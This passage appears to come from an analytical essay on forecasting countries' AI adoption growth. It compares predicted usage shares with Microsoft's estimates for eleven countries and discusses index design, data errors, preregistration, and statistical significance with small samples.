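| Country | Forecast for early 2026 | Microsoft's estimate | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 70.0% | 70.1% | +0.1 |
| Singapore | 69.1% | 63.4% | −5.7 |
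| Norway | 53.4% | 48.6% | −4.8 |
| Ireland | 49.2% | 48.4% | −0.8 |
| France | 48.2% | 47.8% | −0.4 |
| Denmark | 31.4% | 31.2% | −0.2 |
| Germany | 31.2% | 31.1% | −0.1 |
| Poland | 31.1% | 31.0% | −0.1 |
| United States | 31.0% | 31.3% | +0.3 |
| South Korea | 30.5% | 37.1% | +6.6 |
| Japan | 19.7% | 22.5% | +2.8 |

The forecast is within half a point for six of the eleven countries, and its root mean square error is 3.1 points. These figures slightly overstate its accuracy, since nobody knew the world's growth rate in advance. But South Korea grew fastest of any country in 2025, so the typical error across all countries may well be smaller. To improve on this forecast, an index would have to help predict the misses, mainly that Singapore and Norway would grow more slowly than the world and that South Korea and Japan would grow faster. The AIPI ranks Singapore above Japan and South Korea,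 so a forecast based on it alone would have wrongly put Singapore's growth above theirs.

Errors in the usage data could also make an index seem to predict growth when it doesn't. Microsoft's figure for Denmark, for example, is probably much too low. If Microsoft corrected it next year, AI use in Denmark would appear to grow very fast. Denmark has one of the highest AIPI scores, so the index would seem to have predicted that growth, when it had only identified a country where use was already high. Using a different source for the outcome would not remove this problem, because the error in the starting level would remain. Averaging several sources for the starting level, such as telemetry, web traffic and surveys, would reduce it.

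The researcher would also need to decide beforehand whether to measure relative growth or growth in percentage points, because readier countries could come out ahead on one and behind on the other. Registering such decisions is useful because readers can then see when a prediction fails, as Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño's did for middle-income countries. If the scores come from a language model, its training would have to end before the period being predicted.

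Results for rich countries should appear separately, because a forecast for all countries can succeed just by separating rich countries from poor ones. But there are few rich countries, so a test limited to them can miss weaker correlations. With 22 countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.42 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold, compared with about 0.20 for 100 countries. Following the same 22 countries through several periods would help somewhat, but less than adding new countries would.

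Most of the material for a first attempt already exists. The IMF has published its 2023 scores, and Microsoft has released estimates for several periods. A researcher would keep only the 111 economies that have their own figures in Microsoft's estimates. Studying advanced use would have to wait until Anthropic and OpenAI publish country figures for their coding agents.
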